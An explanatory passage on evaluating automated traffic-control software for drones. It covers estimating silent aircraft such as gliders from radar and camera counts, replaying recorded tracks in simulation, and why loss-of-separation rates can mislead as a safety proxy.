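Researchers could estimate the number of silent aircraft by comparing radar tracks with ADS-B broadcasts and counting the tracks without a match. Radar misses some small, slow and low aircraft, so a second sensor would help. Suppose radar finds 60 silent aircraft near an airfield, cameras find 50, and 30 aircraft appear in both counts. The cameras therefore found half of the aircraft that radar found. If they also found half of all the silent aircraft, the total is 100, and both sensors missed 20. The real total is probably higher, because some aircraft, such as small white gliders, are hard for both sensors to detect.

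The useful figure is the number of encounters per flight hour on the routes where the software will operate, because a national average would hide local differences. Gliders gather around particular airfields on sunny afternoons, and drones on a route next to one could meet more gliders in a day than drones on another route meet in a year.

Recordings also show how such aircraft fly. Testers can replay a recorded glider in the simulator and let the policy steer the traffic around it. The replayed glider never reacts to the other aircraft, which is unrealistic if the real pilot would have seen them and turned, but accurate if the pilot would never have noticed them. Replay therefore suits unresponsive aircraft better than almost any other kind of traffic.

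Because accidents are too rare to learn from quickly, safety analysts also count the more frequent events that precede them, such as conflicts and losses of separation, as Hunger and colleagues explain. A new system would produce enough of these to analyse within months. But the proportion of losses of separation that end in a collision is estimated from traffic under human control. A policy that rarely lets aircraft get too close, but responds poorly when they do, could have fewer losses of separation than a human controller and still be more dangerous.
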